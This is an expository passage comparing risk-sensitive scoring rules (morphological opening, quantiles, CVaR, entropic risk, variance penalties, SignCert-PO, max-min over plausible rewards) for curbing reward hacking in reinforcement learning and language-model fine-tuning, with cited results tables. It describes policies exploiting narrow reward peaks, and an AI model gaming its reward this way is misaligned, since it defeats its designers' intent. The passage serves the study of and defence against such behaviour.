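Photo software removes bright specks without shrinking larger bright objects by replacing each point with the minimum over its neighborhood, then replacing each point in the result with the maximum over its neighborhood. In a reward landscape, the minimum removes narrow peaks and widens pits. The maximum then spreads out the surviving peaks and shrinks the pits back to their original width, but it cannot restore the peaks that were removed.

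Equivalently, a point keeps its reward only if it belongs to some ball of radius ρ in which every point scores at least as much. With ρ = 0.3, no ball fits inside the exploit at a height of 30, so the exploit's score falls to 0.3. The pit keeps its depth and shape because the ground on either side is broad. Applying the operation a second time changes nothing, whereas each round of averaging flattens the landscape further.

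Opening removes the widening, but it also removes the safety margin that the minimum keeps. On the example's hill, it creates a plateau from 0.34 to 0.94 units from the pit's centre, and the policy may stop anywhere on it, including at the edge nearest the pit. If something could push the system off course after training, the plain minimum is safer. Opening also requires a nested search, because the minimum has to be found separately for each candidate for the maximum.

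Opening may be more useful as a detector. Subtracting the opened reward from the raw reward leaves only the narrow peaks, so the difference is about 29.7 at the exploit and zero in the pit. The reverse operation, *closing*, takes the maximum first and fills narrow pits. Subtracting the raw reward from the closed one gives about 49 in the pit and zero at the exploit. A designer could log the two differences separately and send each to the right person.

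### Quantiles and the average of the worst cases

A minimum depends on a single point, which may be an outlier, and a quantile is less sensitive to outliers. The 10% quantile of the perturbed rewards is the value that a tenth of the copies fall below, so an exploit keeps its high score only if more than 90% of the copies still benefit from it. A pit of low reward lowers the quantile sharply once more than 10% of the copies fall into it.

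The choice of percentage matters. Turning the reward upside down changes the 10% quantile into the 90% quantile but leaves the median as the median. The median therefore treats peaks and pits alike, as the mean does, and it ignores anything that affects fewer than half the copies. On the example landscape with a noise scale of 1, the median puts the policy in the middle of the pit, while the mean still avoids it.

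Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used both the mean and quantiles to protect game-playing agents from an attacker who slightly alters what the agent sees. They add Gaussian noise to every observation and look at the distribution of final scores. Let ε be the largest change the attacker can make at each step and H the number of steps. They prove that the p-th percentile of the score under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without one, where

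p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ),

and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below z. If ε√H equals σ, the median score under attack is at least the 16th-percentile score without it.

The corresponding guarantee for the mean is much looser because it depends on the range between the lowest and highest possible scores. In tests on the video games Pong and Freeway, the percentile guarantee was far closer to agents' scores under real attacks. Wu and colleagues used the median in those tests and count its resistance to outliers as an advantage, but that resistance is a fault when the outlier is a disaster.

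Even a low quantile ignores how far below it the worst scores lie. With a noise scale of 3, only about 7% of the copies around the summit land in the example's pit, so the 10% quantile puts the policy back in the middle. It would still do so if each of those copies scored a million points lower.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, corrects this by averaging the rewards in the worst fraction α of cases. Suppose that one copy in a thousand loses 1,000 points. The mean falls by 1, the 10% quantile hardly changes, and the CVaR of the worst 10% falls by about 10. With α = 0.1%, the CVaR falls by the full 1,000. High scores outside the worst fraction don't count, so if most copies miss an exploit, raising its score doesn't increase the CVaR.

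Scoring by only the worst copies takes more samples than averaging over all of them. With 30 copies, the worst 10% is three copies, and the other 27 scores serve only to identify those three. To get ten copies in the worst 0.1%, a program would need about 10,000 copies.

### Language models trained on their worst answers

Researchers have trained language models with CVaR, but they ranked different answers sampled from one model rather than copies of the model perturbed with noise. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to toxicity and the sentiment of generated text. The resulting models outperformed ordinarily trained ones on the paper's measures, but their text was slightly less natural as judged by perplexity (how unlikely the words are according to a language model).

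In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of α affects the result. They trained a very small language model, with 70 million parameters, to avoid harmful answers. A separate model then scored its answers for safety, with higher scores meaning safer answers. The table gives the average score for the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers.

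| Share of worst answers used in training | Worst 20% in the test | Worst 80% in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 30% | 7.01 | 9.12 |
| 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 70% | 5.47 | 9.16 |
| 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Four of the five models have nearly the same values in the last column, but the scores of their worst answers differ by up to three points. Someone who looked only at the broad average would have no reason to prefer the safest model.

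On this task, caution had almost no downside. On another, which rewarded positive film reviews, the model trained on its worst 10% scored 0.79 over the worst 80% of its reviews, while the one trained on its worst 90% scored 0.89. Over the worst 20%, the first model scored higher, at 0.66 against 0.29. The standard deviations there were about 0.25, so these differences are less certain. Liu, Wu and colleagues also trained one model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose the degree of caution later. It scored 8.54 on the worst 20% in the safety test, nearly as high as a separately trained model.

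However, most of the worst fifth of answers are not rare disasters. A one-in-a-million answer is still only one in 100,000 of the worst 10%. Training also makes bad answers rarer, as intended, which leaves fewer of them to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model happens to produce it, and that methods based on CVaR usually need many samples for the same reason.

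One solution is to train a second language model to produce the very bad answers that the first is most likely to give. Training then lowers the probability of those answers in the first model, alongside the usual training on average reward. In a toy test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, short enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while the new method kept reducing it with almost the same average reward.

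Each step took about twice as much computation. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues allowed for this by giving every method the same number of samples, so their method made half as many updates to the main model. The second model has to find a bad answer before training can suppress it, but it searches for bad answers rather than relying on chance.

A smoother rule, *entropic risk*, uses every sample but gives low rewards exponentially more weight:

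−(1/τ)·log E[exp(−τ·f(x + σε))].

A larger τ means more caution. The formula reverses the exponential transform that preserves the tallest peak, so it preserves the deepest pit instead. It can easily be too cautious. With τ = 1 and a noise scale of 1, the pit in the example pushes the policy about nine units away, where it earns a raw reward of roughly 2 out of a possible 10. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets up a comparison of this rule with CVaR in training language models for safety.

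### Subtracting the spread

Another rule subtracts a multiple k of the standard deviation from the mean:

E[f(x + σε)] − k·SD[f(x + σε)].

Engineers use versions of a penalty on the standard deviation in robust design, where they may prefer a part that performs slightly worse on average if small manufacturing errors affect it less. Negating the reward changes the sign of the mean but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the penalized average treats peaks and pits differently.

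Suppose a share p of the copies lands in a pit and loses L, while the rest all get the same score. The mean falls by pL and the standard deviation rises by L√(p(1 − p)), which is much larger when p is small. If one copy in a thousand loses 1,000 points, the mean falls by 1 and the standard deviation rises to about 32. A narrow exploit of height E that benefits a share p of the copies adds pE to the mean and E√(p(1 − p)) to the standard deviation, so if k is 1, it lowers the total score whenever fewer than half the copies benefit.

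This is also the rule's main flaw, because it penalizes unusually high scores. Suppose one policy's copies all score 5, and another's score 5 except for one in a hundred that scores 100. The second policy is never worse, but its standard deviation is about 9.5, so with k = 1 it gets −3.5 while the first gets 5. CVaR would not rank the second policy below the first.

The same idea works with several reward models in place of several copies of the policy. If three models score an answer 30, 0 and 0, the average is 10, and subtracting the standard deviation lowers it to about −4. If the scores are −50, 10 and 10, the average of −10 falls to about −38, so a danger reflected in only one model's score lowers the result more than it would in a plain average.

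Penalising disagreement has had mixed results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tested such a method on a summarisation task, using three reward models. A larger reward model, standing in for human judges, compared each summary with a human-written one. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with the method won 6.1% of the comparisons, down from 15.7% before this training. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy from another family won 59.6%, compared with 66.9% when trained on a single reward model. Ensembles cannot help when all the members make the same mistake, because then there is no disagreement to penalise.

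### The rules on the same landscape

The next table applies these rules to the one-dimensional example. The first two numeric columns give the score that each rule assigns at a scale of 1, and the last two give the raw reward at the point the rule scores highest. The scale is the radius for the minimum and opening, and σ for the other rules. The values are calculated exactly, so they don't include sampling error.

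| Rule | Score on the exploit | Score in the pit | Raw reward earned, scale 1 | Raw reward earned, scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 | −40 |
| Median | 0 | 9.7 | −40 | −40 |
| 10% quantile | 0 | −13 | 9.5 | −40 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0 | −30 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −4.4 | −7.4 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Minimum | 0 | −40 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Opening | 0 | −40 | 9.0 to 10.0 | 4.6 to 10.0 |

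The minimum looks best here, but this example has only one dimension, so a program can check every point within the radius. With thousands of parameters it would have to search for the lowest point, and any pit the search missed would have no effect on the computed minimum. The mean at a scale of 1 performs respectably here and needs no search. A designer who knew that all the pits were as wide as the exploits might reasonably keep using the mean.

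At a noise scale of 3, maximizing the average of the worst 10% of rewards avoids the pit by choosing a policy that earns almost nothing. That is safe in the example, but a medical assistant that avoids mistakes by never giving useful advice can also do harm.

### A worst case that weakens penalties too

Whether taking a worst case preserves penalties depends on what counts as worst. Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, which perturbs the reward model's weights and takes the worst case separately for each answer.

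The language model writes several answers to a prompt, and each gets an *advantage* A, its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The reward model computes its score from a list of features h of the answer, multiplied by a list of weights. SignCert-PO asks how much those weights would have to change before the sign of the advantage flipped. The answer is

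Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, with ε the size of the change it wants to guard against.

This assumes that an answer with a positive advantage is worse than it looks and that one with a negative advantage is better. Both advantages move towards zero by ε‖h − h̄‖, so peaks and pits again shrink by the same rule, without any averaging over noise. If an answer has an advantage of −1, lies 2 units from the average features, and ε is 0.6, its advantage becomes +0.2, and training will make the answer slightly more likely.

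The method makes such reversals routinely. For each batch, it sets ε so that a chosen share of the answers have the sign of their advantage reversed, and one reported setting makes that share 40%. A severe penalty usually keeps its sign, since an advantage of −10 in the same position would only shrink to −8.8. Mild penalties that rest on a few features are at greater risk of reversal, such as a reward model's small penalty for a dose that is ten times too high.

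SignCert-PO works well against ordinary reward hacking. With it, the 1-billion-parameter policy won 60.0% of comparisons, up from 21.0% under standard training. SignCert-PO had the best result in five of six settings. In the sixth, it won 66.0%, while another method won 78.3%. Ono and colleagues tuned every method with the same larger reward model they used to judge the final results, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

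They avoid using one shared worst case because a single change to the weights, applied to every answer, pushes the correction to training in the same direction for all of them, whether or not the reward model is reliable about a particular answer. They call this uniform pessimism. The objection is fair for exploits, but a designer who fears rare dangers could still treat each answer separately and apply the correction only to positive advantages. This would shrink fragile rewards and leave penalties unchanged. It would be more cautious, but it might bring back some errors that the symmetrical version corrects, because reward models also penalise good answers by mistake.

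### The worst of many possible rewards

All the rules so far start from one proxy reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward function that could plausibly be the true one, and train the policy to do well under the worst of them.

They start from a reference policy that behaves acceptably. A reward function is plausible if, in the situations that the reference policy meets, its correlation with the proxy is r. They also fix its average and its spread. For each policy π, the worst plausible reward has an exact solution, and training maximises

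r·E_π[R] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[R]²).

R is the proxy, rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one under the reference policy. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions. The policy mostly follows the proxy when r is close to 1 and stays close to the reference policy when r is small.

They compared this with ORPO, an earlier method that relies on one proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. The figures are in standard deviations above or below the reference policy's average reward. In the table, "worst" means the worst plausible reward.

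| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst, ORPO | Worst, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The new method improved the worst case on every task, often enormously, as expected of a method that optimises it. But true reward fell on three of the five tasks. In the pandemic simulation, ORPO did worse than the reference policy and the new method did slightly better, so optimising the worst case prevented actual reward hacking.

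Restricting the set of plausible rewards can recover some of the loss. In a second version, Liu, Sun and Zheng considered only weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The true reward rose to 16.5 in traffic control and 3.7 in the pandemic simulation. A designer can also see from the worst reward's weights which features the policy could exploit. But the restriction helps only if the list of features is right, and the list won't include a danger the designer forgot.

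Unlike the rules that use a single proxy, this method offers some protection against dangers that the proxy doesn't record. If the reference policy never goes near a dangerous action, plausible rewards there can be arbitrarily low, so training strongly discourages the learned policy from going near it. In practice, a neural network has to estimate which situations the reference policy visits, and the estimate can miss rare ones. The reported worst cases also leave out situations that the reference policy never visits.

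The protection is weaker if the reference policy sometimes encounters the danger. Suppose the proxy matches the true utility perfectly except for one unrecorded disaster, which happens once in 10,000 actions regardless of the proxy's value and lowers the true utility by 1,000 standard deviations of the ordinary reward. The correlation between the proxy and the true utility is then about 0.1 instead of 1. A designer who hasn't thought of the disaster would probably assume a much higher correlation, and the true utility would then lie outside the set of rewards that the policy was trained to withstand.
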